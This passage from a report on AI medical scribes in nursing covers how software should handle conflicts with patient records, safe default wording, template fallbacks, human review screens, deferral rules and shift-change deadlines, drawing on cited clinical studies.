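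| Minor history, such as the year of an old operation | File the entry with a visible note of the conflict | A short delay in resolving it rarely causes harm |

The system should block a draft completely only when the draft and the record disagree about who the patient is. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in cardiac arrest whom staff allowed to die because of a "do not resuscitate" order from another patient's record, which someone had opened by mistake.

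But the system should not base this block on details in the draft. The census showed that scribes invent names and sexes when the audio leaves them out. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an experimental scribe wrote the wrong date of birth for nine of 100 simulated patients. A rule that compared the draft's date of birth with the chart would have blocked those nine notes, although they belonged to the right patient. Scanning the patient's wristband at the start of the dictation is more reliable, although Weatherford and colleagues note that staff sometimes scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside.

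Resuscitation status needs special care because a scribe may capture only part of a long conversation. If the patient tells the nurse "I wouldn't want all those machines", a draft might record this as a decision. The software should pass the remark on to the responsible doctor and never use it to change the order.

What counts as minor history depends on the patient. Even a detail like a fall last winter matters when nurses decide whether a patient can walk to the bathroom alone.

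The main argument against requiring many answers is that clinicians stop reading the questions. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama received in 2023. Each alert paused the order until the prescriber accepted or overrode the warning. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts, and 98.7% even when the exact drug they had ordered was on the patient's allergy list.

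Many of these overrides were probably reasonable, since in 70% of the alerts the patient had received the same drug before. But they create a dangerous habit. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they could often predict a false alert and would pick a meaningless reason to dismiss it. Prescribers gave "allergy information not correct" as the reason only 469 times, so the reasons they chose are weak evidence of how accurate the allergy lists were. The study covered orders, not documentation, and did not include nurses without prescribing authority, but a nurse who faces the same question ten times a shift could easily develop the same habit.

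Blocks can also cause harm directly. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* mentions an alert that was almost impossible to override and led to clinically important delays in treatment. Weatherford and colleagues give the example of US national guidance that used to recommend clinicians have only one patient's record open at a time, to prevent orders for the wrong patient. A randomised trial and several other studies found no reduction in such errors, and clinicians got around the limit by using colleagues' logins or giving orders verbally. The guidance no longer recommends the limit.

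However, replacing every block with a passive notice would go too far. The review of computerised alerts found that randomised trials supported only alerts that interrupt the user. Studies of passive alerts also reported good results, but none was randomised. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined one passive measure, showing the patient's photograph in the chart, across more than 2.5 million orders. Clinicians placed fewer orders for the wrong patient when the chart showed the photograph, but this was a cohort study, so something else may explain part of the difference.

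Interruptions seem to work best when they are rare. TechTarget reports on a review of alerts that block an action. One study in the review attributed clinicians' acceptance of these alerts to their rarity. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and clinicians accepted it more readily.

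At the mismatch rate found in human nursing notes, a scribe's draft would contain eight unsupported items. If the scribe asked about every one and each answer took 20 seconds, the nurse would spend almost three minutes per note on questions, without a good reason to read each one. If it asked only about true conflicts over an allergy, a medicine or a side of the body, and one item in ten involved such a conflict, the nurse would have good reason to read each question and would get fewer than one per note on average.

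### Why software should not settle a conflict by itself

Automatically updating the record from the draft could let a scribe's error destroy correct information, even though the update would be convenient and the conversation is usually newer. The aspirin allergy that one scribe invented from an inaudible answer would enter the allergy list, and a false "no known allergies" would delete a real allergy. Such errors would then affect every later order instead of a single note.

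Changing the draft to match the record is just as risky and harder to notice. If the software changes "left" to "right", the nurse sees what everyone expects after an operation on the right hip, and the possible new symptom disappears. The draft also passes the record check, because the software has removed the only evidence of a conflict. Once the nurse signs, the chart contains a new note dated today that appears to confirm the old information. The next reader has even less reason to doubt the error than if the old note had been copied forward.

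One way to prevent this is to write the draft from the conversation alone and compare it with the record afterwards. But the draft will then lack facts that nobody says aloud. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* found that 32.9% of the facts missing from drafts of 3,000 visits existed only in the patient's record. The system can add such facts separately, each with its source and date, so the nurse can tell what the patient said today from what someone entered in 2019.

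No study seems to have tested what deployed scribes do when the conversation contradicts a record they can read. The census could not test this because its products had no patient records. However, *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) includes reports from clinicians that a scribe recorded patients' existing conditions incorrectly and added conditions that patients did not have. It is unclear from these reports whether the scribe had misread a record or misheard a conversation.

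A second source of evidence can help even without access to the record. Menz and colleagues had ten pharmacists record simulated interviews about patients' medicines while wearing camera glasses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote two medication histories for each of 100 test recordings, one from the video with sound and one from the sound alone. With video, 98% of the 2,160 details were correct, compared with 81% from sound alone.

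Nearly all the improvement came from fewer omissions, which fell from 358 to 10. Video showed labels that nobody read aloud, so accuracy for the strength and form of medicines rose from 28% to 97%. Wrong statements fell only from 52 to 36, a difference that could be due to chance. With video, the model still mistook one combination tablet for another and recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg. Conditions were close to ideal, with good lighting, new labels and the medicine packages present in every interview. The researchers had tuned their instructions for video, which may have put the sound-only version at a disadvantage.

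In one interview, the patient had a prawn allergy, but the scribe working from video recorded no known allergies. The system had no link to a health record. Comparing the draft with a record would have exposed the error if the record listed the allergy, but not if it also read "no known allergies".

In the invented case, the model could also leave out the penicillin rash and write "no known allergies". The draft would then agree with the record and the check would pass. So the software has to compare the record with the transcript as well as the draft, at least for allergies, medicines and the other fields where a conflict requires an answer.

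## Template text and default values

When no draft passes the checks, the system can insert fixed text that a person wrote in advance. This text always fits the form, appears at once and can't contain a new hallucination. But anything it states about today's findings is a guess, because it was written before the nurse saw the patient.

Inserting data from a patient's own record is safer than inserting generic findings. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* describes templates at one Veterans Affairs medical centre that let clinicians insert either generic text, such as a set of physical examination findings, or a list from the patient's record, such as allergies or recent vital signs. The list repeats what a person or device has already recorded, while the generic findings are the same for every patient and describe an examination that may not have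 happened.

Fixed text, such as a standard sheet on when to call the ward after a hip replacement, also works well when it is true for everyone who might receive it. In the paediatric emergency trial, families understood template-based discharge documents about as well as edited AI drafts.

### A template filled from checked facts

Chen (2026), in *CausalOdyssey*, describes a system that uses a template as its last resort. It takes a patient's coded symptoms and ranks the rare diseases that might explain them, using Gemma 4 26B, an open model that runs on a local computer. As it works, it keeps a trace, which is a log of the symptoms, candidate diseases, genes and evidence it has used. At the end, it produces a short summary for the clinician:

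1. The model writes up to seven sentences, with instructions to name only diseases, symptoms, genes and articles that appear in the trace.
2. Ordinary software looks up each of these in the trace.
3. If any is missing, the model receives the software's objection and gets one retry.
4. If the second attempt also fails, the system discards the whole summary and fills a fixed template with facts from the trace.

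In a test on 1,122 patients from public case collections, 279 (24.9%) received a summary written by the model, and the other 843 received the template.

Chen explains the low pass rate in two ways. In one passage, Chen says the model tended to invent plausible citations, such as the number of a medical article. In another, Chen attributes the rate to a strict check "rather than a weak Narrator", the part that writes the summary. Both could be partly right. Invented citations would call for a better model or better instructions, whereas a check that rejects sound summaries would itself need fixing. Reading a sample of the rejected summaries and counting how many contained unsupported content could show which problem is more common, but Chen reports no such count.

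Discarding the whole summary over one bad citation also raises the fallback rate. Suppose a summary has six sentences and each has a 71.5% chance of passing. All six pass in 0.715⁶, or 13.4%, of attempts. With two attempts, the chance of a usable summary is 1 − 0.866², or 25%, almost exactly the observed success rate. So a model could have a 75% fallback rate even if most of its sentences pass the check. A nursing system that replaced only the failed sentences would keep far more of the draft.

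The paper's appendix describes a different procedure, in which the software removes the citations it cannot find and keeps the summary. This would be worse than the template because the clinician would still read the unsupported statement, but without the faulty reference that might have exposed it.

The template repeats the trace faithfully, but the system's first-choice disease was right for only 35.3% of patients, so many templates must have named the wrong disease. In a nursing note, a template filled from a misheard transcript would likewise repeat the error in tidy, official wording.

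A high fallback rate can also hide a breakdown. During development, Gemma returned empty replies until Chen changed a setting. Staff may not notice a failed model if the system already shows the template to 75% of users, whereas a jump from 5% to 100% would be obvious within an hour. With a 75% fallback rate, a hospital should also ask what the model adds. The summary step took a median of 9.5 seconds, and three in four patients received text that software could have assembled immediately.

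### A fallback that sent critical patients to the wrong queue

The template in CausalOdyssey at least draws on facts about the patient. In *KinyaMed*, Bayizere (2026) reports on a fallback that supplied a judgment instead. KinyaMed sorts symptom descriptions written in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. When no model was loaded, an early version fell back on matching keywords. On a test set, the keyword matcher sent most of the critical cases to the routine queue with a confident message and caught only a small minority.

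Bayizere gives only the direction, because the script that produced the exact rates was never added to the project's public code and the rates cannot be reproduced. No clinician has checked which cases count as critical, and no patient has used the system. The reason for removing the fallback doesn't depend on the exact rates: "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged". An error message would have prompted a member of staff to read the case.

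KinyaMed now fails closed. If the model is missing, times out or cannot classify a case, the software instructs staff to triage by hand and records no urgency. If the model gives a low-confidence answer, the case goes above urgent and routine cases in the queue, because a case whose urgency is unknown may be serious. Patients in every category get the same kind of message, which always ends with instructions for escalating and never tells them that they can wait.

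Bayizere also built a layer of fixed rules that can raise a patient's urgency but never lower it, and the database rejects any entry that breaks this restriction. The list of trigger words is empty for now because no clinician has approved one. The same restriction would suit a nursing default, which could add a prompt to check something but never remove one.

Neither CausalOdyssey nor KinyaMed writes clinical notes, so a hospital can't use their results to predict how often a nursing scribe would need a template. Their designs are still useful, since one falls back on stored facts and the other no longer uses a guess as its fallback.

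### What clinicians documented and what observers saw

Doctors put generic findings in their notes long before AI scribes. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, compared such notes with what happened during the visits. Observers followed nine emergency physicians in training through 180 patient encounters at two American teaching hospitals, recorded the conversations and checked off each part of the physical examination. The physicians thought the study was about how they spent their time.

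The physicians documented far more in their notes than the observers could confirm. In the review of systems, a set of questions about symptoms in each part of the body, the physicians documented a median of 14 body systems, while the recordings supported a median of five. Overall, the observers confirmed 38.5% of the documented systems. For the physical examination, they confirmed 760 of 1,429 systems (53.2%).

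Much of the gap in the review of systems comes from one stock sentence. In 97 of 177 notes, the physician stated that all other systems were negative, meaning that the patient had no other symptoms. Berdahl and colleagues counted this as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Observation confirmed 755 of 1,961 systems with the sentence included and 707 of 1,304 without it. By subtraction, the sentence added 657 systems to the notes, of which observation confirmed only 48 (7%). The physicians who used it had discussed a median of five systems, compared with four among those who listed every system, so it reflected little extra questioning.

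The study doesn't prove that templates caused the false entries. Berdahl and colleagues suspect text that the software fills in automatically, but did not separate it from what physicians typed. American payment rules at the time also rewarded longer documentation. A senior physician signed each note, so a few of the unconfirmed findings may have come from an examination the observers did not see. However, the researchers resolved doubtful cases in the physicians' favour, and three of the original 12 physicians withdrew their data after learning the study's real purpose.

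The errors were concentrated in areas unrelated to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers could not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region (5%), compared with 27 of 33 of the ears, nose and throat (82%). Most of these errors probably did no harm, but a normal finding recorded for an unexamined area is most dangerous when nobody expects a problem there. In the invented case, everyone is watching the right hip, and a default of "left leg normal" would hide the new pain that could indicate a clot.

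All the participants were physicians, and nurses' templates may produce a smaller or larger gap.

### Templates that ask instead of answering

A template can also leave a field blank and only remind the clinician to fill it in. *Adherence to Evidence‐Based Guidelines and Implications When Designing Electronic Documentation* compared urinary catheter records at a hospital with an electronic template to those at a hospital without one. Staff with the template recorded the insertion date for 54% of patients, compared with 35% at the other hospital. They recorded who inserted the catheter for 44%, compared with 12%, and the volume of water in the balloon that holds it in place for 36%, compared with 7%.

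The two hospitals may differ in other ways, so the template may not explain the whole result. Even with the template, nearly half the patients had no insertion date recorded, and only 11% had a planned removal date. Prefilling the insertion date with today's date would complete the field for every patient, but the date would be wrong for those who arrived with a catheter already in place, and an overdue catheter would look new.

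Prompts can also change what people write elsewhere in a note. *Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department*, a systematic review, includes a 1989 Canadian study of a form for patients with head and spine injuries. With the form, physicians recorded the medical history and the time of the incident more often, but treatment plans less often. A hospital that adds a template should therefore check the whole note, not only the parts the template was meant to improve.

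### Reports of harm from preset values

Default values have harmed patients, although few reports describe serious harm. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013), a state body that collects reports of medical errors, analysed 324 reports involving default values in electronic records. Of these, 314 (97%) described errors that did not harm the patient, six described unsafe conditions, and four described temporary harm. These figures don't measure how often defaults cause errors, because nobody knows how many defaults staff accepted without trouble or how many errors went unreported.

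The four harmful cases show how differently a default can go wrong:

- A patient received too much of a muscle relaxant because someone accepted the default dose.
- Another received an extra dose of morphine because the default time came too soon after the last one.
- An antibiotic stopped automatically at a default end date, and the patient's temperature spiked.
- A default note stated that a drug was to be given "per respiratory therapy". The nurses therefore left it to the respiratory therapists, who were not giving it, and the patient's sodium level kept rising.

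The last case is the closest to documentation. The default assigned a task to someone who had not taken it on, and the nurses reasonably believed it, though they would have asked if the field had been blank.

The most common source of the wrong data was a default that nobody changed. In other reports, the system overwrote what a user had entered or filled in a field the user had left blank. Nine reports concerned defaults that no longer matched clinical practice. The authority's analyst, Erin Sparnon, advised hospitals to consider whether staff can easily tell which values a person entered and which the system entered.

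### Prefilled consent

A lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleges that patients' charts contained false statements of consent. Sharp began using Abridge's ambient scribe in April 2025, as de Marco (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, says he learned of the recording only by reading the notes from a July appointment. According to the complaint, the software automatically added statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even when neither had happened. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients.

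These are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them. Saucedo's lawyers filed the proposed class action on 26 November 2025, according to *New class action targets healthcare AI recordings*, an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips. Both Sharp and the lawyers declined to comment to de Marco. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, written some months later after patients sued two other Californian health systems, describes the Sharp case as still open. The reports don't establish whether the wording came from a template, a language model or a shortcut that clinicians used.

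The risk is easy to avoid whatever the court decides. Fisher Phillips advises organisations to switch off any automatic consent statement, require someone to confirm consent manually and log the confirmation. Software can't reliably detect consent from the recording, because a clinician should ask for it before the recording starts. Statements that a clinician has reviewed a note, like the one in Stanford's emergency notes, need the same precautions. Review is the main safeguard against the scribe's errors, and if software filled in the statement before anyone had read the draft, the note could record a review that hadn't happened.

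### What a default may state

A default appears whenever it is triggered, regardless of what happened at the bedside, so it is safe only if it is true in every case that can trigger it. Two kinds of statement meet this condition. The software can state that it has no value for a field, because it can check that itself. It can also repeat a chart entry with its date and source, because the chart does contain that entry, even if the entry is out of date.

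A default may report a gap or quote a dated entry, but it may not assert a normal finding, an action or a consent. Those depend on what someone saw, did or agreed to, which the software cannot check when the information is missing.

The phrase "clean and dry" means both that the wound looks normal and that somebody looked at it. The first may well be true, since most wounds are fine two days after surgery, but in the invented case the second is certainly false.

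Filling in "clean and dry" by default also makes it harder to trust notes by nurses who did inspect the wound. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with fresh wounds, 3% of the wounds have a problem, and nurses inspect 900 of the wounds and notice every problem. They record 27 problems and 873 clean wounds. If the system fills in "clean and dry" for the other 100, the phrase appears in 973 charts, and a colleague can't tell which ones to trust. About one in ten describes a wound that nobody inspected, and three of those wounds have a problem. If the system marks the missing assessments as missing instead, colleagues can rely on all 873 clean entries and easily find the 100 wounds that nobody inspected.

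For the uninspected wound, the default should therefore read "No wound assessment recorded", with the last dated entry beside it. As with other blanks, the default should change to "not assessed" only if the nurse confirms that no assessment was done.

The table applies the rule to other nursing fields. The wording is a suggestion, and no study seems to have tested it.

| Field | Safe default | Unsafe default | What could go wrong |
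|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | "No pulse recorded", with the last reading and its time alongside | 78, or the last reading in today's column | A colleague treats an old or invented value as current |
| Wound | "No wound assessment recorded" | "Clean and dry" | Nobody checks the wound |
| Side of pain | "Side not recorded" | The side of the operation | A new problem in the other leg goes unnoticed |
| Allergies | "Allergy list, 14 March 2019: no known allergies. Not confirmed today." | "No known allergies" | An old entry looks like a new answer from the patient |
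| Medicine | "No dose recorded" | "Given as scheduled" | The patient misses a dose |
| Task for another team | "Nobody assigned" | "Per respiratory therapy" | Each team leaves the task to the other |
| Patient teaching | "No teaching recorded" | "Patient advised and understood" | The patient goes home without the advice |
| Consent to recording | "Consent not recorded" | "Patient consented" | The chart contains a false legal statement |

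The allergy default applies only when the conversation didn't cover allergies. In the invented case, the patient mentioned a penicillin rash, so the system should show the conflict instead.

Even a safe default can mislead if the software stores it badly. If the 09:00 pulse is missing, the software should show the 05:40 pulse beside the empty field, because entering it in the 09:00 flowsheet column would make it look like a 09:00 reading. The software should also display old entries from their original place in the chart instead of copying them into the new note. The check for required fields should count a default as missing data, or "No pulse recorded" would pass as a completed pulse. A default should never replace something a nurse typed.

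The main argument for prefilled normal findings is speed. If half of the 631 to 875 flowsheet entries that Jacques and colleagues cite per shift were normal, and choosing "normal" took two seconds each time, a nurse would spend 11 to 15 minutes a shift on those entries. That time matters, but a button can reduce it without a default. A nurse who has inspected the wound can press "clean and dry" once to fill in colour, drainage and dressing together, so the finding enters the chart only if somebody chooses it. Each button should cover only what a nurse checks in one look. A single button for the whole body would bring back the problem with "all other systems negative".

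## Handing the work to a person

A default such as "No wound assessment recorded" makes a gap visible, but someone still has to inspect the wound. The hospital has to decide who receives the handoff, what they see, how long they have to respond and what happens if they don't.

### Who receives the problem

The problem should go to someone who can still find the answer. That is usually the nurse who dictated the note. The nurse may remember the pulse and knows whether "left" was a slip of the tongue. A colleague knows neither, but can measure the pulse again or ask the patient where it hurts. Documentation staff work from the recording, often outside the hospital. They could correct "nifedipine" to "ibuprofen" or move text to the right heading, but they can't find out whether anyone inspected the wound.

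The question has to change with the recipient. Only the nurse who took the pulse can answer "What was the pulse?" A colleague needs a request such as "Please measure the pulse". The new reading goes into the chart under the time it was taken, and the earlier entry stays blank.

Each question also needs a single named recipient. If it goes to the whole ward, everyone can reasonably assume that somebody else will answer.

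### Services in which people corrected the drafts

Documentation staff used to check every draft in some ambient documentation services. Nuance, a Microsoft company, launched one such service, Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX), in 2020. According to Healthcare Dive, a person reviewed the notes before they entered the physician's record system, and the review could take a few hours. In March 2023, Nuance announced DAX Express, a "fully automated" version that used GPT-4 and produced drafts in seconds (Nuance, 2023).

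Speed was the main reason for the change. *The impact of nuance DAX ambient listening AI documentation* (2024) followed 99 clinicians who used the older service in 2022 and found that their after-hours work in the record increased. *Enhancing clinical documentation with ambient artificial intelligence* suggests that the wait for the human reviewer may have delayed the clinician's final check until the evening. Abridge, the scribe in the second study, took a median of 76 seconds per draft in July 2023 and 38 seconds by April 2024.

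A later programme at Massachusetts General Hospital casts some doubt on this explanation. AI drafted the notes, and a remote scribe corrected them and entered them in the record. I.M. Matters' *Ambient documentation appears to reduce clinician workload* (2025) reports that after-hours work fell by 41.7% within 50 days. So human review doesn't have to mean evening work, at least when the scribe also takes over the clerical steps. But only 66 of 181 eligible clinicians joined, and volunteers may benefit more than others would.

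The hospital's parent organisation still switched to AI without the remote scribes. Its chief medical information officer, Rebecca Mishuris, called the hybrid a "stepping stone" and did not expect it to scale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI scribes' benefits stack up at Mass General Brigham*. Each additional note requires more paid human time, while AI computing costs are falling. Some companies still sell human review. ScribeEMR's *What Is a Hybrid AI Medical Scribe* advertises a trained scribe who checks each note before the physician sees it.

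None of these sources reports how many errors human checkers removed, so it is hard to know how much the change reduced safety. Some of the work moved to physicians. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. Note quality with AI was similar for adults and lower for children. Physicians who used AI wrote more of the text themselves and spent more time on the notes.

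### What the reviewer sees

The simplest screen shows the whole draft and leaves the reviewer to find the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, tested a careful version of this, in which each section of the AI draft appeared beside a chart of the patient's readings. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports for patients with chronic diseases. Reports of this kind usually took them at least 15 minutes to write.

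Three physicians changed only about 8.3% of the drafted text and raised one minor concern. But they rated the time saved at 4.79 on a scale where 5 meant no different from writing by hand. They read every draft in full because they remained responsible for it, and the checking took up the time that drafting had saved. The physicians rated the time saved rather than measuring it, but their ratings suggest that more accurate drafts won't save much time if clinicians must still verify every line.

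Clinicians can miss errors even when they read a note in full. In a vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%.

A second kind of screen highlights the items that failed a check. Software built by Bedi and colleagues uses red for doubtful sentences in the draft and blue for source sentences that the draft may have left out. In 75 reviews, the marks raised the share of omissions covered from 50.4% to 79.0% without adding time, but the clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%. The rest of the gain seems to come from omissions that the software displayed but the clinicians did not identify themselves.

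Showing only the failed items would hide errors that the checks missed. A reasonable compromise is to put the failed items first, require an answer to each, and keep the rest of the draft visible below. Related entries should stay together, so the question about which side the pain is on appears next to the pain score of "6 out of 10".

Source links can make each check faster, but only if people use them. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that health professionals may not have time to open cited sources, and that a citation alone can make a statement look verified. It recommends exact quotations. In the invented case, the screen could show the words before and after the alarm beside the empty pulse field, so the nurse would not have to search the transcript. Software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, but deciding whether it fully supports the statement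 takes judgment.

There is little evidence that links help reviewers. Becker's Hospital Review reports that NYU Langone planned a trial after adding links to its summaries, but the trial would compare clinicians with and without the whole tool, so it could not isolate the effect of the links. In the pilot by Zhang and colleagues, physicians rated the ease of finding information at 5.08, about the same as in their usual work, even though they had the charts alongside.

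A third option is to have the nurse hear the clip and answer the question before seeing the model's draft. This would be too slow for a whole note but could work for a single value if the draft might bias the nurse's answer. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such bias among eye surgeons in India who edited AI answers to patients' questions. One surgeon normally tells patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair but left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong".

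### Typing a correction or instructing the model

Sharma and colleagues also compared ways of making corrections. Nine surgeons answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told GPT-4o what to change. Other surgeons in the group then rated the answers without knowing how they had been written.

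| Method | Time per answer | Time per answer, edited drafts only | Drafts edited | Harmful ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52.0 seconds | Not applicable | Not applicable | 14 |
| Editing directly | 27.9 seconds | 50.2 seconds | 23.6% | 7 |
| Instructing the model | 46.4 seconds | 85.3 seconds | 35.4% | 5 |

Direct editing saved time because the surgeons left three quarters of the drafts unchanged. Editing the rest took about as long as writing new answers. Giving instructions took longer still, with an average of 2.6 instructions per edited draft. Answers produced through instructions scored slightly better for safety, but harmful ratings were rare with every method.

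Instructing the model to revise a draft can also remove an error without adding the correct information. One draft for patients included the false claim that cataract surgery does not involve a needle in the eye. A surgeon who edited the draft directly changed the answer to "yes", while another, who gave the model instructions, only told it to remove the sentence.

Most corrections to a nursing flowsheet involve a number or an option on a list, so the nurse should type or tap them in directly. If the nurse instead tells the model what to change, the model rewrites the entry, which then has to pass every check again. Instructing the model may be more useful for reorganising a long discharge letter.

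### Learning to defer

In the handoffs described so far, a failed check sends the question to a person. Another approach, called learning to defer, trains a system to choose between answering a case itself and passing it on. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a widely used method. The ideal system passes a case on when

chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the software's best answer is right

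Chow's rule applies a fixed penalty whenever the software gives no answer, but this rule also accounts for the person's mistakes. If the software is 70% likely to be right and the person 60%, the case stays with the software.

In its basic form, the rule counts only wrong answers and treats the person's time as free. It would interrupt a nurse to improve accuracy from 90% to 91%. A designer can include the cost of the interruption. Let *h* be the person's chance of being right, *s* the software's chance, *E* the cost of an error and *C* the cost of asking. Asking is then worthwhile when

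(*h* − *s*) × *E* > *C*

Suppose a nurse would be right 99% of the time and asking the nurse counts as a loss of 1. If the software gives a pulse value a 90% chance of being correct and an error counts as a loss of 100, asking prevents an average loss of 9, so the system should ask. If it gives an 85% chance that the patient mentioned a sister and an error counts as a loss of 4, asking prevents an average loss of 0.56. That is less than the loss from asking, so the system should not ask.

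Even when a question is worth asking, someone has to be free to answer it. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each person gets per working period, because a load that is balanced over a month can still be uneven from day to day. On a ward, the period may need to be an hour, because a nurse who can handle 12 questions in a shift can't handle all of them while giving out the evening medicines.

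Most of this research also assumes that a person's accuracy stays constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks a person's recent accuracy, and it outperformed the standard method on three tasks. The people in these tests were simulated, although some of the accuracy curves came from real annotators.

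Such a system needs data on whether the person's earlier answers were right, but on a ward nobody routinely checks a pulse that a nurse has just remeasured. The software would also hand over fewer cases as a nurse tires towards the end of a shift, and might then record a doubtful pulse. The hospital can instead ask a less tired colleague or leave the field blank.

The rule also depends on how accurately people judge a case on their own, which is another reason to ask them the question before showing them the draft's answer.

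A hospital probably doesn't need a trained deferral system for facts that staff can check at the bedside. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the person may have information the software lacks, and a nurse can measure the pulse again. A fixed rule to ask whenever the recording contains no number is easier to test. Learning to defer may be more useful for judgments, such as which possible omissions deserve a person's attention.

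### Staff time for 1,000 notes a day

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 notes a day and each flag takes four minutes to resolve. At the benchmark omission rates Fox and colleagues measured, the pipeline's 61 flags would take about 4 hours of staff time and the single prompt's 109 would take about 7. At the rates for commercial scribes, the work would take more than four times as long.

| Check and source of the rates | Flags a day | Staff hours a day | Minutes per omission found |
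|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, benchmark | 61 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Single prompt, benchmark | 109 | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Pipeline, commercial scribes | 270 | 18.0 | 13.5 |
| Single prompt, commercial scribes | 505 | 33.7 | 15.4 |

The four minutes per flag is an assumption, and review time may differ between the two checks because only the pipeline identifies the missing fact. If each flag took two minutes to review with the pipeline and six with the single prompt, the benchmark workloads would be about 2 hours for the pipeline and 11 for the single prompt. These figures cover only omissions. A check for unsupported content with a 2.7% false-alarm rate could add up to 27 false alarms, or nearly two more hours at four minutes each.

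The daily total doesn't show the busy periods. Suppose the hospital has two shifts a day and half of the notes arrive in the last two hours of each. With 109 flags, those four hours contain 218 minutes of work, so one person would be busy 91% of the time and a queue would form whenever several flags arrived together. At other times that person would have little to do. But someone has to be available 24 hours a day, so whoever answers the flags needs other work they can interrupt.

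### Who pays for the checking

At 7.3 hours a day, the flags take up about 2,650 hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time posts. If the hospital doesn't fund that time, nurses will have to take it from patients or from their own evenings. Staff can lose free time even when a tool saves time overall. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that an AI scribe at Stanford's emergency department reduced documentation during the shift by 72.6 seconds per patient but added 9.1 seconds after it, in the physicians' free time.

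The first weeks may be the hardest. In the Massachusetts programme, after-hours work rose by 32.1% by day 10 before it fell, according to I.M. Matters. A hospital should therefore reduce workloads when it introduces a scribe, and should not count on savings until they appear.

Some nurses will get more flags than others, because speech recognisers make more errors with some groups of speakers and noisy wards produce more unclear recordings. A nurse with 12 flags in a shift would spend 48 minutes on them, while a colleague with three would spend 12. Managers should treat a high count as a fault in the equipment, not as a sign of careless dictation.

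The staffing plan should count checking flagged outputs as work and provide cover for the nurse's patients during that time. The nurse in charge also needs time for unanswered questions. If a ward has more flags than its staff have time to check, it should go back to manual charting until the hospital fixes the cause or adds staff.

### Deadlines and the change of shift

The deadline for an answer should depend on when a colleague will next act on the entry. Waiting for the signature is too slow because a draft can stay unsigned for days. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes in Pediatric Hematology—Oncology*, clinicians closed 47.8% of notes made with a scribe within a week, compared with 80.8% of other notes. The scribe made no clear difference after adjustment for appointment length and other factors, but more than half of the notes made with it still took over a week to close.

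On a ward, most questions should be answered by the change of shift at the latest. Suppose the question about the side of the pain is sent at 09:13 and is still unanswered when the day nurse goes home at 19:00. The night nurse finds the patient with pain in the left leg and a chart that reads "Pain 6 out of 10, side not recorded". The day nurse could have explained in a few seconds that the pain was new that morning. The night nurse can't tell when it started and may assume that the day team has dealt with it. If the cause is a blood clot, treatment has already been delayed by almost ten hours.

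The system should list the open questions half an hour before the shift ends, while the day nurse can still return to the bedside. It should assign any that remain to the next nurse by name, and the day nurse should mention them at handover. If the next nurse doesn't accept the questions, the system should send them to the nurse in charge, so that nobody has to stay late to keep them open.

The system must never treat a missing response as approval. A field with no answer stays blank, and opening a message does not stop the response timer. The software that Zhang and colleagues tested applies this principle strictly. It marks a case urgent whenever the patient misses an essential check, such as a daily blood pressure reading for someone with hypertension, regardless of the other data. Of the 24 cases, 14 were urgent, though the researchers had deliberately chosen patients at higher risk.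 A ward should apply such a rule to only a few fields, or staff will stop noticing the urgent label.

### The message in the invented case

The nurse finishes dictating at 09:12. A minute later, this message appears on the nurse's handset:

For example, a nurse might receive five questions about their 09:12 assessment of the patient in bed 12, grouped by deadline. By 09:25, the nurse is asked to confirm whether the low blood pressure of 98/54 is correct, repeat or type in the pulse reading that the system did not pick up, and say whether the pain is on the left, right, both sides or elsewhere. By 10:15, they are asked whether the patient reported a reaction to penicillin, and can answer "yes", "no" or "can't confirm now". By 15:00, they are asked whether they inspected the wound, which the assessment did not mention. Unanswered questions go to M. Reed, the nurse in charge.

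The message gives a bed number instead of a name because other people may see the screen. As soon as the nurse confirms the blood pressure, the system files it and alerts the responsible doctor.

If any of the first three questions is still open at 09:25, the nurse in charge receives a request for action. With all three open, it reads:

> **Bed 12: please see this patient or send someone by 09:35**
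>
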